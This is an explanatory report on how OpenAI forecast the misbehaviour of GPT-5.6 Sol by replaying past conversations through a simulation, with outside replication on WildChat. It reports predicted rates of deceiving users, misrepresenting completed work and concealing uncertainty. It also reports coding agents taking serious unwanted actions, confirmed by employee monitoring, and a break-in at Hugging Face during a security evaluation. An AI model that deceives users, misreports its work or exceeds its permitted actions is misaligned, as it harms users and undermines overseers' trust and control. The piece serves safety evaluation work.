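When OpenAI checked its improved simulation on GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user. These figures measure only how realistic the simulation was, whereas errors in the forecasts for GPT-5.6 also depend on whether people use a new model in the same way as the old one.

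OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5 on average. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also forecast that the model would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often and conceal uncertainty about 10% less often.

Some of these changes may be noise. OpenAI used a statistical test that can wrongly flag up to about one in ten unchanged categories, and it didn't correct for testing many categories at once. But it compared one simulation with another, so errors that affect both models equally should largely cancel out.

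For coding agents, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. This is the only forecast that OpenAI could confirm when it published these figures. Its monitoring, which covered only its own employees' use of the model, showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI gave no exact figures for the match, but the simulation correctly predicted that this behaviour would get worse in a model that was better in most other respects.

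The ChatGPT forecasts appeared at release, before there were real conversations to compare them with. OpenAI had published similar estimates for GPT-5.5, but later changed its method so much that it could not check them fairly.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts of the same kind. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, versus 50% for guessing.

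The method can't measure rare failures with either source. OpenAI doesn't expect it to work for behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A model may also behave in new ways in settings that the old conversations don't include. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a security evaluation, which neither ordinary chats nor employees' coding sessions would have reproduced.
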